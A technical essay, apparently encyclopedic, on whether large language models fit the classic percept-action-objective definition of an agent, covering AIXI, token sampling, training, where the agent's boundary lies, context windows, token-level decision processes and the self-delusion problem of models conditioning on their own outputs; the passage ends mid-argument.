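# Whether large language models fit the percept-action-objective model of agents

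## The standard model of an agent, and how a language model writes text

A large language model is a computer program that uses a neural network to produce text one small piece at a time. Given some text, the network computes how probable each possible next piece is. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chat assistants, coding tools and products sold as "AI agents" all use this procedure.

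In the older and more exact sense used in artificial intelligence, an agent is something that receives inputs from an environment, acts on that environment, and is judged by how well its behaviour meets an objective. Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), calls the approach built on this idea the standard model of the field: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." Much of what researchers know about goals, planning and rational choice concerns agents in this sense. How much of it applies to a language model depends on how well the model fits the description.

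### Percepts, actions and the agent function

The usual definitions come from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (third edition, 2010), Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A *percept* is the agent's input at one instant, and the *percept sequence* is the complete history of everything the agent has perceived. The *agent function* maps every possible percept sequence to an action,

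$$f : P^* \to A,$$

where $P$ is the set of possible percepts, the star marks sequences of any length, and $A$ is the set of actions. The *agent program* is the concrete thing that computes this function on some physical machine.

A thermostat set to 20 °C has the current temperature reading as its percept and two actions, heating on and heating off. Its agent function assigns "on" to every percept sequence that ends in a reading below 20 °C and "off" to all the rest. Because earlier readings make no difference, the thermostat is what the textbook calls a simple reflex agent. Different agent programs can implement this same agent function, such as a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes a circuit, or a few lines of code on a chip.

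Very different programs can implement the same agent function, so a description of what a system does with its inputs doesn't determine how the system works inside. In principle, someone could write out an agent function as a table with one row for each percept sequence. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would have at least $10^{150}$ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that looked up its moves in such a table could have exactly the same agent function as a program that searched ahead for good moves.

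The definition of an agent is also very weak, because any mapping from percept sequences to actions satisfies it. A faulty thermostat that leaves the heating off whatever the reading still qualifies, since it implements a constant mapping. Russell and Norvig give the example of a pocket calculator, which one could view as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =". They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Russell lists corporations, nations and thermostats among the things the notion covers.

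So a language model counts as an agent once somebody names its inputs and outputs, whether or not it has goals. The description can still be useless, as it is for the calculator. The textbook also gives a stricter criterion, under which a self-driving taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent, rather than like a leaf blowing in the wind, if that vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. This criterion includes an objective, which the bare definition omits.

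### The performance measure

A *performance measure* scores the sequence of environment states that an agent's actions produce. For each possible percept sequence, a *rational agent* selects the action with the highest expected score, given those percepts and whatever knowledge it started with. Because rationality depends on the expected score, an action can still be rational if it turns out badly. For example, a thermostat may waste fuel by turning on the heating just before someone opens all the windows, but it could not have predicted that from its readings.

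Rationality is relative to a measure, which whoever judges the agent chooses, typically its designer. Russell and Norvig show this with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If the measure awards a point for each clean square at each time step, this robot is rational because no other agent has a higher expected score. If the measure also deducts a point for every move, the same robot scores poorly because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

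The thermostat's score also depends on who judges it. A tenant who wants the room near 20 °C will rate it highly, but a landlord who cares only about his gas bill would prefer the faulty one that never turns on.

Designers can also choose a bad measure. If a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up, it can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The textbook advises scoring what one wants in the environment. It also warns against scoring an agent by its own opinion of its success, since the agent could then get a perfect score by deceiving itself. A lamp next to a thermostat's sensor can make it read 20 while the room is at 15, but the tenant's measure is the temperature of the room.

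These measures need not exist inside the agent. The thermostat contains a threshold of 20 that its rule compares with the reading, but no score that ranks a slightly cold evening above a freezing one and no record of the gas bill. Russell and Norvig say that their vacuum cleaner, a rational agent, "has no idea what its utility function is". They reserve *utility function* for a performance measure that an agent contains and uses to choose its actions. Agents built around explicit goals or utilities are more flexible. A taxi with an explicit destination can be sent somewhere new by changing that destination, whereas a taxi that ran on fixed reflexes would need new rules for every turn. But an agent can also be rational without containing a utility function. The textbook adds that any rational agent must behave *as if* it had a utility function whose expected value it tries to maximise.

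An objective can therefore correctly describe or score what a system does even if the system doesn't contain that objective and use it to choose. The tenant's measure does this for a working thermostat. For a system this simple, even describing it by an objective is a matter of convenience. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out that "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat, an example they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and his "intentional stance".

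### The model in mathematical form

The formal version puts the agent and its environment in a loop. At step $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $x_t$. The record of all this is the *history*,

$$h_t = a_1 x_1 a_2 x_2 \ldots a_t x_t.$$

Two rules then generate the history of actions and percepts. A *policy* $\pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and an *environment* $\rho(x_{t+1} \mid h_t a_{t+1})$ gives the probability of each percept after the history and the latest action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) sets out the formalism with a policy that names a single action. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) uses the wider form, with a probability for each action. A language model needs the wider form because software usually picks its next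 token partly at random. The only condition on the environment is that an action cannot affect earlier percepts.

To bring in an objective, Veness and colleagues split each percept into an observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, the reward. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect over the next $m$ steps:

$$V^\pi_\rho(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \cdots + r_{t+m} \mid h_t \,\right].$$

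An optimal policy makes this as large as possible after every history. Suppose the room is at 18 °C, each step with heating raises the temperature by one degree, each step without it lowers the temperature by one degree, and the reward is minus the distance from 20 °C. Over three steps, the working thermostat produces temperatures of 19, 20 and 19, for a total reward of −2. The thermostat that never heats produces 17, 16 and 15, for a total of −12.

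In this version, the agent receives the reward as part of its percept. A real thermostat receives no such number, and the person who keeps the score is outside the loop. In Orseau and colleagues' version, percepts contain only observations, and a separate function assigns a value to each stretch of history, whether or not the agent ever receives that value. This version is closer to the textbook's idea of a measure that belongs to the judge, and it is easier to apply to a system that gets no reward signal while it runs.

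Much of the literature uses a simpler setting, the Markov decision process. In this setting, the current state of the environment contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the policy can depend on the state alone. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the environment still has such a state, but the agent receives only an incomplete or noisy observation of it and must use the history or a summary of that history.

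An agent seldom knows which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent deals with this by considering a whole class of candidate environments, giving each a weight, and adjusting the weights as percepts arrive. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the limiting case. Its class contains every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step $k$, out of a lifetime of $m$ steps, in one line:

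$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ is a program that might be generating the percepts, $U$ is a universal computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum runs over the programs that reproduce everything AIXI has perceived so far together with some possible future. Shorter programs get more weight, and one that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The term in square brackets is the reward still to come. The alternating sums average over the percepts, which AIXI does not control, and the maxima pick the best actions.

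No computer can run AIXI, because it is only limit-computable, which means that a calculation can converge on the right action but can never confirm that it has reached it. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour, much as statisticians treat their own ideal principles. They built a scaled-down approximation, which Hutter reports learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

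AIXI and the thermostat are very different, but both fit the standard model. AIXI chooses its actions with a formula that contains its objective, while the thermostat has only a threshold.

### How a language model writes text

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokeniser splits it into *tokens*, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and a text is a sequence $x_1 x_2 \ldots x_t$ drawn from it.

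The network takes such a sequence and computes one score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(x_{t+1} = i \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}.$$

The operator sets the number $T$, called the temperature. After the words "The room was too", an imaginary model at $T = 1$ might give "cold" a probability of 0.5 and "warm" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.2 over everything else. Halving the temperature squares the ratios between the probabilities, so the odds of "cold" against "warm" rise from 5:3 to 25:9. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1.

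All of this yields a list of probabilities and no text. A separate step, *sampling*, draws one token at random according to the list. If the draw gives "cold", the software appends it, and the network computes a fresh distribution for whatever follows "The room was too cold". The loop goes on until the draw gives a special token that marks the end, or until the text reaches a length limit. Because each token depends on all those before it, the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

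$$p(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}).$$

While a language model writes, its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, ordinarily stay fixed. Only the text changes from one step to the next. (Implementations store intermediate results to save computation, but the text and the parameters determine these.) A language model in use is therefore a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. A policy has the same form, since it maps a history to a distribution over the next action. This similarity alone settles very little, because the bare definition of an agent is so easy to meet.

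Training sets the parameters in two phases. In the first, developers collect an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. At each position in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the log-loss, a penalty that is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a *base model*. Russell describes GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a very large network trained to predict the next word in a sequence.

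A base model continues text the way similar text tends to continue. Given a question about thermostats, it may answer the question, add four more questions because questions often come in lists, or carry on as a forum thread. Its training loosely matches one component of AIXI, the weighted sum over programs that predicts what will come next, with the rewards and the maximising removed. But AIXI predicts only percepts and treats its own actions as given, while a base model assigns probabilities to every token in the text, whoever wrote it.

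The second phase is *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant or a tool-using system. Developers usually begin with further prediction training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions followed by helpful answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and the software adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training also teaches models to write out their working at length before answering, and to write commands that other software runs.

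A post-trained model writes text by the same loop as a base model. It computes a probability distribution over the next token, draws a token from it, appends that token to the text, and repeats. Post-training changes the probabilities. If a user asks about thermostats, the model will nearly always answer, because post-training has made other continuations improbable.

Russell and Norvig's textbook has terms for this division between training and use. They divide a learning agent into a performance element, which selects actions, and a learning element, which modifies the performance element using feedback from a critic. The critic applies a fixed performance standard, which they place outside the agent. For a language model, the log-loss and the post-training reward belong to the critic, and the software that adjusts the parameters is the learning element. Companies usually give users only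 the performance element, which receives no penalty or reward while it answers.

### Fitting one to the other

A program can be an agent even if, like a language model, it deals only in text. Russell and Norvig's examples of agents include programs whose whole environment is keyboard input and characters on a screen. They say that what matters is how complex the relationship is between behaviour, percepts and performance measure. One of their examples is an interactive English tutor. Its percepts are what the student types, its actions are the exercises, suggestions and corrections it displays, and its performance measure is the student's score on a test. Many people now use chat assistants as English tutors.

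The designer of the tutor decides in advance what counts as a percept, what counts as an action and what the score is. In the mathematical version, every item in the history is labeled $a$ or $x$ from the start. A language model's text, however, is a single sequence of tokens from one vocabulary. The network computes a distribution after each token in the same way, whether a user typed it, a tool returned it or the language model generated it. Anyone applying the standard model to a language model must therefore specify which tokens are percepts, which are actions, and what the objective is.

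Four candidates for a language model's objective appear in the literature. The first is accurate prediction, which is what a base model is trained for. The second is an implied reward, a function that someone constructs afterwards from the model's own probabilities so that those probabilities are optimal under it. The third is the reward that developers use in post-training. The fourth is the goals of the character whose words the model is producing, such as the helpful assistant in a chat product or a villain in a story.

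## What a language model perceives, and where the agent ends

An agent's percepts are whatever reaches it from outside, so a language model's percepts depend on what counts as outside it. There are at least three reasonable places to draw the boundary. The narrowest boundary includes only the *network*, which takes in the text so far and computes one probability distribution over the next token. Adding the sampler, which draws a token and appends it to the text, gives what can be called the *generator*. The *full system* also includes the tools, such as a weather lookup or a web browser, and the harness, the software that feeds text to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

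### One transcript, three boundaries

OpenAI's guide to the text format of its gpt-oss models contains a short exchange about the weather. The exchange opens with an instruction to use a friendly tone and a description of the available tools. A user then asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The model reasons in one line that it needs the weather function, then writes a tool call that names the city. The call ends in a special token, which makes the harness stop generating text and run the tool. The harness appends the tool's result, sunny and 20 degrees, and starts the model again. The guide's example leaves out the model's final answer, which would be that San Francisco is sunny and 20 °C.

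| Stretch of text | Network | Generator | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | Percept | Percept | Internal |
| User's question | Percept | Percept | Percept |
| Model's reasoning | Percept, once written | Output | Internal |
| Tool call | Percept, once written | Output | Internal |
| Tool result | Percept | Percept | Internal copy of a percept |
| Answer | Percept, once written | Output | Output |

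("Output" is the neutral word here, since an output is an action only if it can change what happens next in the environment.)

For the network, every token is a percept once it is in the text. The network outputs a list of probabilities, which does not appear in the transcript. For the generator, which includes the sampler, the sampled tokens are outputs. They stay in its history, as past actions do in the formal model, and all other tokens come from outside.

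Most of the transcript, including the reasoning and the tool call, stays inside the full system. The developer's instruction is part of the system's design, like the thermostat's threshold of 20, although a developer who rewrites the instruction for every task might prefer to call it a percept. Tool results are harder to label because they depend on what the tool does. A weather tool works as a sensor, so the percept is the reading that arrives from the weather service, and the text that the harness appends is an internal copy. If the tool had only multiplied two numbers, nothing would have come from outside the system.

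The words "San Francisco" in the tool call are a percept for the network, an output for the generator, and a message between two parts of the full system. Only the user's question is a percept under all three boundaries.

It may seem artificial to put the sampler outside the agent, but the network does respond to the sampler's choices as to incoming information. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed text, appended one token that was more or less probable according to the model's own prediction, and measured how the next distribution changed. They used two quantities. The surprise $S$ of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is also the log-loss used in training. The entropy $H$ is the average surprise to expect from a distribution, so it is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and large when many tokens are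 plausible. If $H'$ is the entropy after the new token, they found roughly

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

When $a$ is positive, the next prediction spreads out after a token more surprising than expected and narrows after a less surprising one. The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant $\beta$ was near zero except in chat format, where it was strongly negative, so predictions narrowed even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey also found an internal representation of the latest token's surprise, and they could raise or lower the entropy of the output by altering it.

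Temperature has a related effect. When G. and Lindsey let the base model generate text at temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly constant, but at lower temperatures it fell as unsurprising tokens accumulated. Changing only the sampler changed the network's input and, in turn, what it computed.

### The model's own words among its percepts

A language model receives its own tokens mixed in with its other input, whereas a thermostat has a temperature sensor and a separate switch for the heating. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes the model's output as becoming part of its own "sensory" state, and compares this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

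Role markers explicitly identify who wrote what. In OpenAI's format, special tokens open and close each message, and a header assigns it to one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The markers are tokens too, and the model writes some of them itself, including the header that addresses its call to the weather tool. Other model families use different tokens for the same roles, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

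The assistant's marker can also be attached to text the model did not write. In *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude and that they may insert synthetic ones. On some models, developers can also "prefill" an answer by writing its beginning. In Anthropic's example, the developer asks for the Latin word for ant, offers three options, and starts the assistant's message with "The answer is (". The model adds a single token, "C". The whole message carries the assistant's marker, but only "C" is an output of the generator, and the prefilled words are percepts.

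The marker affects some models more than others. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on identical text placed in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that only the markers differed. In 13 models, the internal representations set the assistant version apart from the other two. When asked who had written a message, seven of those 13 could pick out the ones marked as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. In the six models where the researchers replaced the few internal values that carried the distinction with those from the user version, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The other 12 models neither made the distinction internally nor could report it, at least by these tests.

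A real marker also affects models differently from a written label, but it doesn't always make them more likely to follow an instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions and compared an operator's line in a real system message with the same line in a user message under a plain-text label. When the line came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model tested followed it less often in the real system message, by 6.41 to 48.75%. The tool descriptions, which sit next to the real system message, may cause part of this difference. When the operator's line came last, gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of cases with the real marker and in 54 to 63% with the label.

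Post-trained models can also detect from a text alone whether they wrote it. G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then fed each model all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others' answers. In Llama-3.1-70B, this gap remained even when the researchers removed the chat format completely, but the base version showed no gap. The effect was almost absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Some of it may come from the general response to surprise, since a model assigns low probability to little of its own text. G. and Lindsey did not test long tool-using sessions, where a model's own words alternate with files and search results.

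These signals are relevant to whether a model can distinguish its own outputs from its percepts. Anyone who computes the model's beliefs about the world also has to make this distinction, because a token the model chose is not evidence in the same way as a token it observed.

### Context windows and memory

The *context window* is all the text that a model can refer to while it writes, including the response in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, but long tasks can still fill them.

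When a conversation becomes too long, some of it has to be left out or condensed. In Google's *Manage application history*, the developer's application selects which earlier messages to send. Anthropic offers automatic compaction, in which its software summarises older text when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens. The method in OpenAI's *Compaction* returns a shorter window with an encrypted item that carries earlier information forward.

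Developers can remove text from a model's context even when there is room for it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI advises them to delete the model's earlier reasoning once it has given its final answer, but to keep the reasoning around a tool call until then. In the weather example, when the temperature came back, the context would still include the model's line about needing the weather function. If the user then asked about Tokyo, the context would include the model's previous answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

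Russell and Norvig's agent function allows an action to depend on the whole percept sequence. For a language model, the dependence runs through the window. Write $h$ for the full history, $w(h)$ for the text that the harness puts in the window, and $g$ for the model's probabilities given that text. The policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid h) = g(a \mid w(h)).$$

Two histories that leave the same text in the window lead to the same probabilities. This does not disqualify the model as an agent, just as ignoring old readings does not disqualify the thermostat. Whether the limit is imposed from outside depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. If the agent is the generator, the selection $w$ is part of its environment and determines which past text it receives. If the agent is the full system, $w$ is part of the agent program, and summarising old text is one of the agent's ways of handling a long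 history.

The network retains nothing from the conversation between calls. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, the harness has to send the earlier text again unless the provider stores it. OpenAI can keep messages, tool calls and tool results in a lasting conversation record. Anthropic is testing a version that expires five minutes after the last request. In both cases the memory is in a database, and the network receives its contents as new input.

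The network on its own is a simple reflex agent if the whole window counts as its current percept, because it computes its output only from that percept. If each token is a separate percept, it responds to a long sequence of percepts. A notebook file that the model writes and later reads through a tool is similarly ambiguous, since it is part of the environment for the generator but memory for the full system.

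### Whether outputs affect later percepts

In the formal model, the environment's rule $\rho(x_{t+1} \mid h_t a_{t+1})$ allows the next percept to depend on the agent's latest action. When training software scores a base model on existing text, it does not. The next token is the one that the author of the text wrote, whatever the network predicted:

$$\rho(x_{t+1} \mid h_t a_{t+1}) = \rho(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t).$$

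G. and Lindsey point out that this phase of training gives a model no incentive to predict the consequences of its own outputs, since the data contains no such consequences. A thermostat with its wire to the boiler cut is in the same position, because it still takes readings and sets its switch, but the switch no longer affects the room.

If the agent is the network alone, a base model can affect its percepts once somebody uses it to generate text, because its probabilities influence which token the sampler adds to the next input. If the agent is the generator, meaning the network and sampler together, those tokens are its own outputs, and it receives no percepts while it writes alone. In a chat, the generator can influence its percepts because what the user types next depends on its answer.

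Tool calls make the model's input depend much more closely on its output. If the model in the weather example had written "London" in its call, it would have received London's temperature. That would have changed only the reading it got, not the weather in either city. With a file-editing tool, the model changes the file itself and may later read back what it changed.

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues identified the missing loop between acting and perceiving the effects as the main difference between language models and the agents of *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which organisms act to make their predictions come true. They counted web search as a minimal version of the loop. They thought a full version requires a model's actions in use to feed back into the training of its successors, for instance through text that it puts on the web. That implies a boundary even wider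 than the full system, around a series of models and the process that trains them. The standard model requires less, because a fixed policy can respond to the results of its earlier actions without any change to its parameters. A model that calls tools does this within a single conversation.

### What practitioners mean by an LLM agent

People who build products with language models usually mean something narrower by "agent" than the textbook does. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Simon Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In this loop, the model requests actions, the harness carries them out, and the results go back to the model until a stopping condition is met. Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter, and a language model sorted them into 13 groups.

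This definition assumes that the agent is the full system, or at least the generator together with its harness, because a network cannot run a tool and a generator can only write a request for one. Willison treats the conversation so far as the agent's short-term memory, which places the storage inside the agent too. It makes little difference to him whether the tools are also inside, but a tool's result is a percept only if the tool is outside.

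*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic models as those that reason, act and interact, whereas ordinary models predict. It describes ordinary models as passive because they produce output only in response to specific input, and agents as having a degree of autonomy.

The survey attributes reasoning, acting and interacting to the language model, but the systems it covers mostly have these abilities only when the boundary is drawn around the full system. "Acting" includes the use of robots, web browsers and other tools, and much of the "reasoning" comes from outside programs that search through candidate answers or return the model's work to it for revision. "Interacting" means exchanging messages with people or other agents, and the messages they send are percepts. If one model assigns work to another, the assignment is a percept for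 the model that receives it, but an internal message for a system that includes both.

Under the textbook's looser definition, a network, a generator and a full system all count as agents, so calling one of them an agent is not very informative without also specifying the agent's boundary. Only Willison's definition mentions a goal, but he takes "to achieve a goal" mainly to mean that the loop stops at some point. The goal may come from the user or from another language model.

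## When writing a token counts as an action

An action must be able to change what happens next in the environment, so whether writing a token counts as an action depends on what the environment is. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually treat the text itself as the environment. On that view, every token the model writes is an action because it changes the text.

### The token-level decision process

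Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the usual definition. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_0, y_1, \ldots$ the tokens of the response. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it:

$$s_t = (x, y_0 \ldots y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_0 \ldots y_t).$$

The first state is the prompt alone. When the model writes the end-of-sequence token, the process enters an absorbing state, where nothing further happens. A language model is a policy in this process.

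A complete Markov decision process also has a reward. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) write "MDP\R" for a process without one. Adding a reward does not change the states, actions or transitions, so the reward can stay unspecified here.

If the prompt is "The room was too" and the model writes "cold", the next state is "The room was too cold". Chan and colleagues point out that the state can't be just the latest token, because "cold" alone doesn't contain enough of the history to determine what is likely to follow. Using the whole text as the state solves this but creates an enormous number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, far more than the $10^{150}$ rows of the chess table.

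This environment is also strange because, until a user or a tool replies, each action has only one possible result. A thermostat can turn on the heating and the room can still get colder if someone opens a window, but a model that writes "cold" always gets back the same text with "cold" at the end. All the randomness between the prompt and the reply comes from the sampler. To cover replies, one can let the environment append some text $o_t$ after each action. This text is empty after nearly every token, but after a tool call it is the tool's result.

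### Tokens, responses and tool calls

A whole response can also count as a single action. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe both a token-level process and a response-level one, in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the process ends after one step. This kind of one-step problem is called a bandit, after the slot machine. The same model is a policy in both processes, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

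If a model gives a wrong answer about thermostats, the response-level process contains one bad action. The token-level process contains several hundred actions, so one can look for the token after which a correct answer became unlikely. Chan and colleagues prefer the token-level process because treating the response as one action rules out feedback on individual tokens. But many of the actions in the token-level process are hardly choices. Once a model has written "San Fran", it formally chooses among 100,000 actions, but one of them has almost all the probability.

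Developers often treat both whole responses and single tokens as actions when training a model. In the standard method of training on human ratings, the reward model scores a whole response as a single action, while the algorithm that adjusts the language model treats each token as an action (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*).

Whether the action is a token or a whole response also affects training. Han and Hu explain that developers usually generate responses with one program and adjust the parameters with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. If every token is 1% more probable in the training program, the ratio for a response of 1,000 tokens is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and a few responses can outweigh all the others. Ratios for single tokens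 stay near 1, but they correct only for the choice made in each state, not for how often each state comes up. Training with them therefore follows an approximation to the real objective, which is reliable only while the two programs' probabilities stay close.

A model that uses tools or plays games also has an environment beyond the text. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only the operations that reach this environment as actions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle and one of the paper's environments, the model writes its reasoning at each turn and then a move between special tags, and the game software reads only the move. Before training, such actions made up between 2.6 and 15.3% of the tokens the models wrote, across four environments and several model sizes. In the earlier weather example, the call that names San Francisco would count as one action, and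 the line of reasoning before it would not count.

He and colleagues then asked which tokens carry useful information for training. They had a three-billion-parameter model attempt the same Sokoban puzzles repeatedly, and checked whether the variation in its results correlated with a frozen copy's uncertainty at each token. Uncertainty at the action tokens did correlate with this variation (0.54), but uncertainty at the reasoning tokens did not. When they gave reasoning tokens less weight in training and uncertain action tokens more, the final success rate rose from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban and, for a much smaller model, from 16.2% to 81.4% on Sudoku.

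These results are consistent with the reasoning having an effect. The language model computes its move from text that includes the reasoning, so changing the reasoning can change the move. Treating the tool call as the action puts the reasoning inside the agent program, which the standard model of agents doesn't describe. That is convenient for studying what happens in the warehouse, but it makes it harder to study how the language model arrived at a bad move.

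### The prize and the frog

Whatever unit counts as an action, actions and percepts look alike once they are in the text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses a small game to show why an agent still has to treat them differently.

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. Let $\theta$ be the number of the prize box, $a$ the box the player opens, and $o$ what the player finds. An expert who has been told $\theta$ always opens the prize box. Somebody records many of these games, but leaves out what the expert was told, and trains a model to predict the recordings.

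As a predictor, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1,$$

so the model predicts the prize with probability 1. This is correct, because the expert never finds a frog.

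When the model plays the game itself, it doesn't know $\theta$, so it samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it picks box 1 and the software feeds this choice back as though it came from a recording, the calculation is the same as before, and the model again predicts the prize with probability 1. The same happens if it picks box 2. The true chance is ½ in both cases. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

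The calculation goes wrong at the term $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert chooses. In the recordings, $\theta$ is a common cause of the expert's choice and of what the box contains, so the choice is evidence about the contents. A coin toss has no such connection to the prize. The remedy is to treat the model's choice as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$, which means that something other than $\theta$ set the value of $a$. The term then cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the belief about $\theta$ stays where it was:

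$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

In general, an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. Opening box 1 gives it no evidence about where the prize is, but if it finds a frog there, it can infer that the prize is in box 2. A model that conditions on its own choice can't infer this, because it gives the frog a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero.

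Ortega and colleagues also simulated a less extreme game, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. When it conditioned on its own past choices, it found the best arm in only one of three runs. In another it pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20. When it treated its choices as interventions, it had mostly settled on the best arm by the end of every run.

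The model got stuck because it became more confident in an arm every time it pulled it and lost. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), so each pull multiplies the odds in that arm's favour by six. A loss should divide those odds by three (0.25 against 0.75), so the two factors together double them. Without the mistaken factor of six, each loss would correctly count against the arm.

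Choosing between conditioning and intervening requires knowing what causes what. In a variant of the game, the host waits for the player to open a box and then puts the prize in it. The player's choice now determines where the prize is, so a probability of 1 is correct. But recordings of the two games would look identical, because both show a box opened at random with a prize inside. A model could not learn which game it is in from any number of these recordings.

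The problem disappears when there is no hidden common cause. For example, if someone writes $\theta$ on the lid, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The problem also becomes negligible when the other observations nearly reveal $\theta$, as they would if the recordings included the tip the expert received.

### Language models reading their own guesses

A base model is trained on text that people have already written, often using knowledge they didn't write down. During training, the model's own outputs are never carried out as actions. When someone later uses the model to generate text, the software feeds its samples back as input in the same form as the training text.

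Ortega and colleagues work through a text of four words in which a user supplies the first and third and the model writes the second. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the user knows or intends but has not said. A network that has learned to predict human text responds to the three words as it would if a person had written all of them:

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x_1 \mid \theta)\, P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)\, P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2).$$

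The factor for $x_2$ doesn't belong there, because the model wrote that word without access to $\theta$.

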